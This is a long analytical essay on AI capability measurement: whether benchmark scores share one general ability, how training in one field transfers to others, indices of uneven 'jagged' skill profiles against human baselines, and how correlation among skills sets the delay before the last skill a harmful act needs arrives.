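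They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. Each method could use the complete results of some models but only 50 answers from each new one. In one experiment, the new models were a random selection. In the other, the methods learned from the weaker half of the models and then had to predict the scores of the top 30%. These are the average errors in percentage points for four of the methods:

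| Method | Randomly chosen models | Models better than any seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Item response theory | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Average with a statistical correction | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression was trained on earlier models' results to predict a model's overall score from which questions it got right. It worked well for similar models, but for better ones its error was almost three times that of averaging the 50 answers. With 200 questions, the regression barely improved and its error was still 11.1 points, while the error from averaging fell to 2.0.

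One reason is that the regression's training data contained no high scores. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt used a type of regression that keeps its weights small to avoid fitting noise, which also pulls its predictions towards the scores in that data. The corrected average held up better because it uses earlier models only to adjust the new model's own results.

Some methods avoid this failure. Item response theory, which also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, lost much less accuracy than the regression, although it did slightly worse than the simple average. Ruan and colleagues also successfully used S-shaped curves to predict the scores of stronger models. A formula with a sensible shape seems to extrapolate better than one that only reproduces patterns among known models.

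For nearly all the methods, prediction errors also tended to be larger when a new model got different questions right than earlier models did. A model trained in a new way could therefore be hard to predict even if its overall level was similar to that of earlier models.

The first model to acquire a dangerous skill may well be both stronger than earlier models and different from them. Its developer would learn more from its average score on fifty questions that test the skill than from a regression fitted to those earlier models.

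## Whether one ability lies behind the scores or developers improve everything at once

Forecasters need to know why scores on different tests correlate, because a correlation lasts only as long as whatever produces it. Epoch AI describes two explanations, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a single ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that shared ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, and improving each one takes unrelated work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers fund work on all of them.

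The history of AI includes both narrow and general systems. AlphaGo played the board game Go at a superhuman level and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned mainly to predict the next word of web text, yet they outperformed programs built for particular language tasks.

### Why the scores look the same either way

If the deep explanation is right, the factor model describes how scores arise. The score of model m on skill i is

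score = aᵢ · g_m + a remainder

where g_m is the model's general ability. Now suppose instead that a score depends only on what the developer spent on that skill. If the developer of model m has a budget B_m and always gives the share sᵢ to skill i, then

score = cᵢ · sᵢ · B_m + a remainder

where cᵢ is the improvement that one unit of spending buys. Both formulas multiply one number for the model by one number for the skill, so factor analysis cannot distinguish them. It would find a strong general factor even if no skill helped any other, and that factor would simply be the budget.

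The two explanations lead to different predictions when developers change how they divide their effort among skills. Suppose every developer stops working on translation but keeps improving everything else. Translation would keep improving in the deep case, because general ability is still rising, but would stall in the contingent case. Epoch AI expects that in a contingent world, models would keep improving broadly only while growth and investment let developers pay for each improvement. The difference matters most for skills that no customer wants, since models would acquire those only as a by-product of improving at other skills.

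Epoch AI sees some evidence that scores are correlated because developers improve everything at once. Some of it comes from the small component that sets Claude models apart, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, although such data might also improve other skills.

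### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have argued over a similar question for more than a century. Spearman proposed that a common cause contributes to performance on every test. In people, that cause might be some property of the whole brain. The nearest equivalents in language models are the number of parameters and the amount of computation used in training.

Thomson's alternative, which he published in 1916, was that tests correlate because they share some of the mind's many small processes. If there are N independent processes and two tests draw at random on fractions p₁ and p₂ of them, the tests will share about p₁p₂N. When all the processes vary equally between people, the expected correlation is

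p₁p₂N / √(p₁N · p₂N) = √p₁ · √p₂

With 1,000 processes, a test that uses 810 and another that uses 640 would share about 518, and their scores would correlate at 0.72. A general factor with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 gives the same correlation. For language models, the processes might be small skills such as following an instruction, keeping track of a quantity or checking an earlier step.

A more recent theory, mutualism, which the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, is that initially unrelated abilities help one another grow. A child with a larger vocabulary learns more from a mathematics lesson, and a child who reasons well can work out the meaning of more new words. A simplified version with two abilities is

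x₁ = K₁ + m · x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m · x₁

where K is the level that each ability would reach alone and m is the strength of the help. If K₁ and K₂ are unrelated and vary equally between people, the final abilities correlate at

2m / (1 + m²)

With m = 0.5, the correlation is 0.8, although nothing in the model is general.

Training only one ability and checking whether others improve is a better way to test these explanations than measuring more correlations. Mutualism predicts that other abilities will improve too. Thomson's theory predicts a partial improvement on any test that uses some of the same processes. If the scores have a common cause, they should all improve, provided that the training strengthens that cause and not just the practised skill. If developers have to improve each skill separately, the other skills should stay where they were.

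### Achievement or intelligence

A general factor could also consist mostly of things the models have learned. IBM's Watson computer beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. The psychologist Douglas Detterman argued that this did not show intelligence, because IBM had designed Watson for that game. He proposed testing computers on a new set of IQ tests. In the easier version, engineers could add data and algorithms for the tests. In the harder version, the computer would have to organise the information itself, and Detterman would count only success in this version as intelligence.

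Ilić and Gignac think language models may partly meet the harder challenge, since developers know they should not train on the benchmarks. But they point out that models often fail to apply what they have learned to new situations and make mistakes that people easily avoid. They leave the question open and call their factor "artificial general ability". Gignac and Szodorai went further in an article earlier in 2024, arguing that a test of intelligence needs novel tasks and that, because of how developers train language models, there may be more evidence for achievement or expertise than for intelligence.

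Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence (learned knowledge and skill) from fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). Some AI researchers argue that language models have a great deal of crystallised intelligence but much less fluid intelligence. A person who does very well on a university entrance exam can usually learn an unfamiliar job, but models reached that level in exams while they were still mediocre at many other tasks.

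The boundary is gradual, because a model can also learn general habits, such as trying several approaches, that help with new problems. But if models rely mostly on learned knowledge, their progress in a field will depend on how much relevant training data developers can find or create. Improvement in many fields at once is some evidence against this, but developers may have been collecting data for all those fields.

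### Ten benchmarks and three tests of basic abilities

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributed 75% of the variance in ten benchmark scores across 156 models to one factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and kept only one factor on the basis of parallel analysis. The loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, with tests of coding, mathematics and long documents in between. The study also tested models on tasks that psychologists use to examine basic mental abilities.

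They then adapted three psychological tests. Raven's matrices show a grid of patterns with one missing, which the test taker must fill in. In the spatial working memory test, the test taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and tries not to reopen boxes that cannot contain one. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, the test taker must work out a hidden rule for matching cards and notice when it changes.

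Ten models took these tests in text and image versions and could see their earlier moves. The best ones matched or beat people on text but often did much worse on images. In a hard version of the box search, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 from images alone and 0.99 when the same information also appeared as text. On the picture version of Raven's matrices, accuracy averaged across pattern types was 28% for GPT-5 and 49% for Qwen3-VL, the best of the ten, compared with 81% for people.

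A model's average score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on eleven standard benchmarks, the original ten plus one that combines images and text. This fits the explanation that one ability lies behind the scores, since searching boxes and sorting cards have little to do with graduate-level science. But with only ten models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97.

Scores on the picture matrices were an exception, correlating at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. They correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another set of abstract visual puzzles, among the six models tested on both. Without Gemini 3 Pro, which scored far above the other five on ARC-AGI-2, that correlation falls to about 0.65. Abstract visual reasoning may therefore be a partly separate ability, but the sample is too small to establish this. The data are compatible even with a true correlation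 of 0.6 between the picture matrices and general capability.

Haznitrama and colleagues also told the models what kinds of pattern to look for in the matrices. These hints made no significant difference on average, which the researchers take as evidence that the models are weak at abstract reasoning itself, not at knowing which patterns to consider. A lack of knowledge would be hard to square with this result, but an experiment with ten models could easily miss a modest benefit from the hints.

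### Does practice in one subject improve others?

Researchers have tested this by training open models on one subject, usually with reinforcement learning, and measuring their performance on the rest.

In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), Yin, Fu and colleagues trained copies of a model with four billion parameters. One copy practised on 5,000 competition mathematics problems and earned a reward for each correct final answer. Another answered 5,000 conversation prompts, and a separate model trained on human preferences scored its replies. Everything else about the training was nearly identical. These are the percentage scores:

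| | Before training | After mathematics | After conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Mathematics practice raised the programming score by 24 points, although the problems contained almost no programming. It did not improve the science score, and it improved the conversation score only 45% as much as conversation practice did.

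The mathematics scores suggest that practice may draw out abilities a model already has. Practice on conversation improved the scores almost as much as practice on mathematics, even though the training never used a correct answer as a reference. Yin and colleagues found that 1,000 prompts produced most of the improvement in mathematics and code. Better formatting cannot explain all of the improvement in mathematics, because only 1.8% of the original results on the test were badly formatted answers, and reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20% with either kind of practice. If the model had already learned both mathematics and programming from text, one kind of practice could improve both without the two being a single ability.

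Whether training in one subject improves others also depends on the training method. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning in mathematics to a model with 14 billion parameters. Its score rose from 29.7 to 40.6 on a coding test and from 42.6 to 57.7 on graduate-level science, while its score for following instructions barely changed, from 69.2 to 70.0. When they instead trained the same model to imitate a stronger model's solutions to the same problems, mathematics and science also improved, but coding fell to 21.9 and following instructions to 42.3. They also examined more than 20 public reasoning models and found that most of those that succeeded in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other subjects.

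Some skills seem to need training in their own field. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models on one field at a time, using 3,000 examples from each of six fields. Performance in mathematics, coding and science improved even with training in another field. Performance on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting what a piece of code would do improved much less without training in the same field. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models' earlier training includes a lot of mathematics, code and science, so training in other fields can bring out those skills.

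The contrast is clearest on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver combines clues to fill in a grid. Two seven-billion-parameter models that other researchers trained on mathematics scored 1.0 and 0.6 out of 100. A model of the same size that Cheng and colleagues trained on all six fields, including Zebra puzzles, scored 39.4. Training in one field can even lower scores in another. When Cheng and colleagues trained only on harder mathematics problems, scores on two competition tests rose by about six points, but the HumanEval programming score fell from 82.3 to 73.1. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) also reports that mathematics training helped with puzzles but often made coding worse.

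Researchers disagree about whether training on mathematics is a good way to improve other skills. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found mathematics among the least useful of six fields for improving the others. Practice with tables raised scores on simulation tasks by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 for practice in mathematics. This suggests that simulation depends less on its own practice than Cheng and colleagues thought. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), by contrast, mathematics was the most useful of four fields, and nine of the twelve pairings of a training field with a different test field showed improvement. However, those results are guaranteed minimums for accuracy, and the two papers tested different fields, so their findings may not conflict.

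Training a model on puzzles can also improve its mathematics. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a model further only on puzzles, with an extra reward for unusual correct solutions. Its ceiling on hard mathematics problems rose from 16% to 36%. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8%.

Gains from training carry over less well for agents. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), practice with simulated software tools raised scores on two other agent benchmarks by 7.8 and 9.8 points, while mathematics, science and coding scores held steady or improved modestly. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), agents that practised in one environment improved by an average of only 3.3 to 3.4 points in unfamiliar ones, and sometimes got worse. In preliminary runs in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026),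 agents got worse in unfamiliar environments as they improved in the practised ones.

### When training helps and when it competes

A simple approximation explains how one kind of practice can help, harm or leave another skill alone. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps. For each field i, let gᵢ be the gradient, the direction in which the parameters would have to move to increase the model's error fastest. A training step of size η moves them in the opposite direction. Its effect on another field j is then approximately

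change in error on j = −η · (gᵢ · gⱼ)

where gᵢ · gⱼ is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions. In that case a step that improves mathematics also improves coding. If the directions are unrelated, coding stays the same, and if they conflict, it gets worse. In a purely deep world all the gradients would point roughly the same way, while in a purely contingent world they would be at right angles.

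Yang and colleagues measured this alignment between fields during training and used it to choose which field to train on next. Their method scored up to 2.8 percentage points higher than one based only on how quickly the model was learning each field, so the alignment was real enough to be useful. It was small throughout, which seems to favour the contingent explanation, but noise in the gradients would make it look smaller than it was.

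*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) develops a similar idea into a formal theory in which training has limited resources, so improving one skill takes them from others unless the skills share enough structure to compensate. The theory is compatible with both the strong links the experiments found between mathematics and simple programming and the weak ones between mathematics and Zebra puzzles. All of these experiments used models far smaller than the best commercial ones, whose skills may be linked differently.

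### A network that learned only what it needed

Researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires of a large language model, so they cannot easily tell which ones training has left out. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, avoided this problem by training networks of about 40,000 parameters on an artificial game. In each round, the network sees four weights placed in five slots. The total weight in slot 1, combined with what happened in earlier rounds, determines the odds for the next round. The other four totals do not matter.

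Tsiokos trained the networks only to predict those odds, then used a simple statistical method to read each slot's total from their internal state. For slot 1, the method was right on 26 to 37% of boards before training and 97 to 98% afterwards. For the other slots, its accuracy fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. A more flexible method still recovered those totals about 38% of the time, so some of the information was still there but harder to read. When Tsiokos changed the game so that predictions needed all five totals, the simple method recovered each total on 88 to 95% of boards.

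Another experiment resembles what happens when developers stop investing in one skill. Tsiokos took three networks that could calculate all five totals perfectly, then trained them only on prediction. After a single training step, the networks gave completely correct totals for 13, 2 and 11 of 128 boards. When training also kept rewarding correct totals, the networks were still right on at least 24,419 of 24,435 boards at the end.

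The contingent explanation predicts only that a neglected skill will stall, but here the skill got worse. The size of the training steps mattered a great deal, however. In a later experiment on shorter sequences, networks with a learning rate one-tenth as large still got at least 1,468 of 1,555 right after one step. Tsiokos does not claim that larger systems behave the same way. A language model has far more room for separate skills, and training on varied text favors keeping many of them.

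### Testing models on something they have not practised

Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual that models weren't trained on, then checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. If one underlying ability drives scores across benchmarks, generally stronger models should do better on this one even though no developer prepared them for it. If scores rise together because developers improve many skills at once, general capability should be a poor predictor of scores on this benchmark.

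People outside the companies do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual for them. The published benchmarks are also a biased sample, because those on which the best models do badly tend to attract the most attention. For example, the models have probably seen many puzzles like the picture matrices, since Raven's matrices date from 1938. The matrices' near-zero correlation with general capability is therefore weaker evidence for the contingent case than it seems.

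A more convincing test would use several newly invented tasks that the researchers chose before seeing any model's results and kept private. Each task would need a text version, so that trouble reading an image is not mistaken for trouble reasoning. The test would also need many models from about the same period, so that release dates do not inflate the correlation. With 50 models, an observed correlation of 0.73 would have a 95% interval of about 0.57 to 0.84, narrow enough to distinguish a strong link from a weak one.

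A high correlation would be strong evidence against the view that scores rise together only because developers improve everything at once, but it would not prove that a single ability lies behind them. Thomson's theory predicts the same result, because even a newly invented task would use many small processes that models had practised for other reasons. On either theory, models would be gaining skills that nobody had deliberately trained them in.

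## How far apart the skills stand when measured against people

Correlations don't depend on how high the scores are, so they can't show how far models are ahead of people at one skill or behind them at another. Comparing these gaps requires a common unit, because five points on a mathematics contest may mean something very different from five points on a set of visual puzzles. One possible unit is the spread of people's scores on each test.

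### The jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose an index based on this unit. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, take a model's score x on each task i and calculate

zᵢ = (xᵢ − human mean on task i) / human standard deviation on task i

A z of 1 means that the model is one human standard deviation above the human average. To keep a few superhuman results from dominating, they cap z at a limit in both directions, such as 3 and −3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the capped values across all N tasks:

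J = √( Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² / N )

where z̄ is the mean of the capped values. A model that is equally far above or below people on every task has an index of zero, so a model can be much worse than people at everything and still count as perfectly smooth.

Morris and colleagues give an example using two tests. The AIME is an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, scored out of 15, and ARC-AGI-1 is the set of abstract visual puzzles that Epoch AI also uses.

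| | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its z | Gemini 3 Pro | Its z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z values. It falls from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, because the newer model improved a little in mathematics and a lot on the puzzles.

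Morris and colleagues offer this as an illustration and leave real measurements to later research. Two tasks are far too few to describe a whole profile, and adding a third on which the newer model did badly could reverse the result. The tests' maximum scores also force the index down. Full marks give a z of 2.50 on the AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so any model with perfect scores on both has an index of 0.47, even if its abilities beyond that point are very uneven. Gemini 3 Pro was already within a point of the AIME maximum, so it could improve almost only on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The cap has the same effect, because progress beyond it doesn't count.

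The example also compares the models' mathematics scores with those of contest entrants, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, but their puzzle scores with those of paid online workers. Ordinary adults would do much worse than the contest entrants on the AIME. If both models reached the cap of 3 when compared with ordinary adults, the index would fall from 2.01 to 1.26.

The puzzle figures come from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which tested about 950 people on up to five puzzles each, with three attempts per puzzle. Its 22.8% is the spread in success rates between puzzles, but the index needs the spread between people. That spread was wider, since 33.8% of participants solved every puzzle they tried and 16.7% solved none. Those two groups alone imply a standard deviation of at least 33 points. Some of this spread is luck, because five puzzles are too few to measure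 anyone's ability precisely. Using 33 points in the formula would lower the index from 1.34 to 0.98.

The number of attempts also matters. People solved only 47.8% of the puzzles on the first attempt. Against that baseline, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.29 standard deviations below the average person, and the index would fall from 1.14 to 0.56. The newer model is more even in every version, but the fall ranges from 0.36 to 0.75.

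### Four scales instead of one

A broader comparison has to combine results from many tests that different people and models have taken. The Epoch AI index combines models' results into a single capability number for each model. In an earlier project, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the same scale. The lab cautioned that a model at "Domain Expert" level matches experts only in accuracy on closed-ended benchmark tasks.

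A single scale cannot rank people and models together. If each test taker has one capability number, whoever is ahead on one benchmark should be ahead on all of them. People score 99.9% on VPCT, which asks them to predict simple physics from pictures. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, highly skilled people from other fields score 22%, slightly worse than random guessing. Many models do worse than people on VPCT but better than these non-specialists on GPQA Diamond. The lab could fit people and models on one scale only by leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

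Around the start of September 2026, the lab published a version with four scales. Each test taker has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and each benchmark has four positive loadings, a₁ to a₄, which measure how much each ability counts. The expected score is

score = c + (1 − c) · σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

where d is the benchmark's difficulty, c is the score from guessing (0.25 for questions with four options) and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch index. The people enter as nine groups, from average adults to committees of experts, and the formula treats them exactly like models.

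In this formula, a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires every ability at once, but the calculation did not produce stable values. So the four scales are a poor guide to tasks where one missing skill causes failure.

Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the average test taker has about six. With so few scores, many combinations of abilities and loadings fit equally well, and repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of scales. The lab solved this by requiring experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every scale, with similar rules for other groups, and by assuming that each new release in a model family was likely to improve on the last.

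To check the result, the lab estimated how well each version would predict each score if fitted without that score. It then summed the log probabilities that each version gave to the true scores. The total was about 1,000 higher with four scales than with one, with a standard error of 33. Some of this advantage probably comes from the human groups, which a single scale fits poorly.

### When models would pass each group of people

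The lab named the scales after the benchmarks that depend on them most. These are its main results for three of them:

| Scale | Typical benchmarks | Best models in late August 2026 | Projected dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, WMDP | Above every human group | Already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | Level with skilled generalists | Committees of experts by mid-2027 |
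| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Above average people, level with skilled generalists | Experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |

The fourth scale covers older question-answering tests. People outscore models on it, but nobody has run its defining tests on models newer than mid-2024, so the lab made no forecast for it.

Models lead people by a wide margin on some science tests. On WMDP's chemistry questions, which cover knowledge relevant to weapons, experts with doctorates scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. But every model since 2023 scores above all the human groups on this scale, including models that nobody would have trusted to do research. The lab concludes that the benchmarks mostly test recall across a whole field, which no single scientist can match.

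The projected dates assume that the best models keep improving at the rate of the previous year and a half. Even then, the 95% intervals are several years wide, and much wider for agentic work. Some of the targets are also based on little human data. The lab's list of human scores has no expert results for ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT. The experts' position on the puzzle scale and the forecast that models will catch up with them by spring 2027 therefore depend largely on the assumption that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists.

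Four of the lab's ten runs gave different estimates of human ability from the other six. On average, they placed the human groups 2.7 units lower on agentic work and 0.7 units higher on puzzles. If those four are right, models will soon pass every human group in agentic work but are still worse than the average person at abstract puzzles. Both sets of runs fit the scores equally well, so the data cannot show which is right.

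Results published since then suggest that the puzzle forecast may be too slow. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from 3 September 2026, covers a newer test in which the player must work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. At its highest reasoning setting, it scored 98.6% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning, but 62.7% with software that preserved only the notes it chose to keep.

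*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning competition score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91% in a year. Competitors built those systems specifically for the puzzles, so the rise does not show that general-purpose models improved as much. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, raises a related doubt in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He calls the results impressive but expects performance to be best where answers can be checked, with many problems on open-ended, real-world tasks.

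### Humanity's First Exam

The test by Kelly and colleagues instead uses tasks that people find easy. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout but require the same skill.

Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models every question six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of attempts. To measure consistency, the researchers calculated the chance that four answers drawn from the six would all be correct. One mistake in six lowers that chance to a third, since only 5 of the 15 sets of four avoid the mistake. They multiplied the results for the four questions in a family to get the chance of 16 correct answers in a row. By this measure the five best models averaged 86%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92%.

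These five models average 96.9% accuracy. If mistakes fell at random, a model with that accuracy would get 16 out of 16 answers right only about 60% of the time. The actual figure is higher because the mistakes cluster on questions that a model gets wrong repeatedly. Models from different companies also tend to fail on the same questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the models made very few errors on the other three.

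The 86% does not mean that the best models are less reliable than people, because nobody tested people for consistency. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' accuracy on single attempts. If a person had an independent 9.2% chance of a slip on each answer, they would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. People's mistakes probably cluster, so the true figure is probably higher, but it could easily be below 86%.

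Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models according to one AI judge, and 72% according to a second. The most common problems were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Pictures accompany 58% of the questions, so one would expect many perception errors, though not quite this many.

More reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematics and symbol tasks but by only 3 on vision tasks.

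Models and people also had difficulty with different tasks. Before the researchers removed the questions that people often got wrong, people were most accurate on vision and least accurate on mathematics and symbol tasks, the reverse of the models' order. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. This pattern may not hold for easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed.

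### Are the profiles becoming more even?

Several successive models took the same exam questions, which also gives one way to check whether the gaps are closing. These are the consistency scores for three pairs of models, with the older model first in each pair. The last column is the failure rate in vision divided by the failure rate in mathematics.

| | Mathematics and symbols | Vision | Gap in points | Ratio of failures |
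|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.8% | 30.5% | 40.3 | 2.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 62.4% | 20.9 | 2.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 73.9% | 18.6 | 3.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 90.2% | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.0% | 66.7% | 20.3 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5% | 69.9% | 27.6 | 12.0 |

Vision improved in every pair. The gap in percentage points roughly halved for the Claude and GPT models but grew for the Gemini models. There were only 51 families of vision questions and 40 of mathematics, so the growth in the Gemini gap could be chance, but the large rise in Claude's vision score almost certainly is not.

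The ratio of failures gives a different result for the GPT models. GPT-6 Astra failed 3.5 times as often in vision as in mathematics, and its successor failed 5.8 times as often, because its failures in mathematics almost disappeared. The difference in points is more useful to a user who wants to know how many more picture tasks will succeed, while the ratio is more useful to someone worried about rare failures. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the same objection to the Epoch index, whose intervals depend on modelling assumptions. It compares them with intervals in IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

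The choice of tasks matters even more. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered at least 96% of the picture questions in Humanity's First Exam within four attempts, a minimum that assumes all its failures were on picture questions. On HumanSightBench, the test by Su and colleagues, it scored 65.6% within three attempts. Both tests consist of tasks people find easy, but the gap between the model and people looks almost closed on the first and still wide on the second.

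A large difference between an AI's scores on two kinds of task does not always mean its abilities are jagged. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents' performance on AI research as uneven. Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that the agents passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models. Without human scores on the same work, we cannot tell whether the agents are unusually weak at this coding or whether it is harder for everyone.

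The choice of human group can also determine whether a system scores above or below people. The average test taker solves about 60% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, while a panel reaches nearly 100% if a puzzle counts as solved when at least two members solve it. A system that scores 91% is well above the average test taker but below the panel.

The strongest skills keep improving beyond the range of any test. Kelly and colleagues cite the example of formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question about fluid flow. There is no human average for such a task, and a model that already has full marks on a mathematics benchmark cannot score higher for this progress. Indices built from fixed tests will therefore tend to show skill profiles becoming more even, even if the strongest skills are moving further ahead of the rest.

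Models' weakest skills have clearly moved closer to ordinary human levels, and on abstract puzzles this took little more than a year. But nobody has shown that the gap between their strongest and weakest skills has narrowed. Morris and colleagues expect the unevenness to last, though they accept that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself the skills it lacks.

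## How correlation sets the delay before the last required skill

An outcome that needs several skills becomes possible only when the last of them arrives. Suppose a harmful act requires five skills, and each skill's arrival time is the date when the best models first reach the required level. The last-skill lag is the time from the average of the five dates to the latest one, or how much longer the act stays out of reach than a typical required skill does. Strong correlation among AI skills shortens this lag somewhat, but less than one might expect, and the effect depends on which correlation is meant.

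### A formula for the lag

In the simplest case, a forecaster has no reason to expect any skill before another. All n skills have the same expected date μ and the same standard deviation s, and every pair of dates has the same correlation c. Each arrival time then consists of a common part and an independent part:

Tᵢ = μ + s · √c · Z + s · √(1 − c) · Eᵢ

Z is the same for every skill and might represent the general pace of AI progress. Eᵢ is different for each skill and might represent obstacles that affect only that skill. Z and all the Eᵢ are independent standard normal variables, which follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each date has a variance of s², of which c · s² comes from Z and (1 − c) · s² comes from Eᵢ. Any two skills share only Z, so their dates have a correlation of c.

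The common part moves every date by the same amount, so it has no influence on how far apart the dates are. When we subtract the average date from the latest date, μ and Z cancel:

lag = s · √(1 − c) · (largest Eᵢ − average Eᵢ)

The average of the Eᵢ is zero in expectation, which leaves

expected last-skill lag = s × √(1 − c) × m(n)

Here m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal variables. It is about 0.56 for two, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. This step uses a general result from *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962), which derives the averages of ranked, equally correlated normal variables from those of independent ones.

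With a standard deviation of four years, the formula gives these expected lags in years:

| Correlation between arrival dates | Five skills | Ten skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 0.75 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

Even a correlation of 0.75 only halves the lag, because the square root of 1 − 0.75 is 0.5. Cutting the lag to a quarter requires a correlation of about 0.94, and cutting it to a tenth requires 0.99.

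More skills lengthen the lag slowly. Going from five to ten adds about a third, and even a hundred skills would only roughly double the lag for five. Kabluchko, Litvak and Zaporozhets (2015), in *Mean width of regular polytopes and expected maxima of correlated Gaussian variables*, give a short proof of an upper limit. For any positive number t, the exponential of t times the largest variable is at most the sum of the exponentials of t times each variable, and that sum has an expected value of n · exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms gives

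expected maximum ≤ (ln n) / t + t / 2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln n), where it also equals √(2 ln n). This limit holds however the variables are correlated. For five skills it is 1.79, so with s at four years the expected lag cannot exceed 7.2 years. The limit is tighter if every pair has the same correlation. For five dates, that shared correlation cannot be lower than −0.25, which gives an expected lag of 5.2 years, only 12% longer than with no correlation.

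The actual lag could differ from the expected one. With five skills, s at four years and c at 0.75, the lag averages 2.3 years, with a standard deviation of about one year.

People who want to know how much warning they would get may care more about the period when exactly one skill is missing. In the same example, that period lasts 1.3 years on average. Requiring more skills lengthens the lag but shortens this period, to 1.1 years with ten skills, because more of the dates fall close to the end.

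Correlation also makes it much more likely that all five skills arrive very early. Each skill has a 16% chance of arriving at least four years ahead of its expected date. If the dates are independent, the chance that all five arrive that early is about 1 in 10,000. At a correlation of 0.75 it is about 4%, so multiplying the five separate chances together would underestimate the risk by a factor of several hundred.

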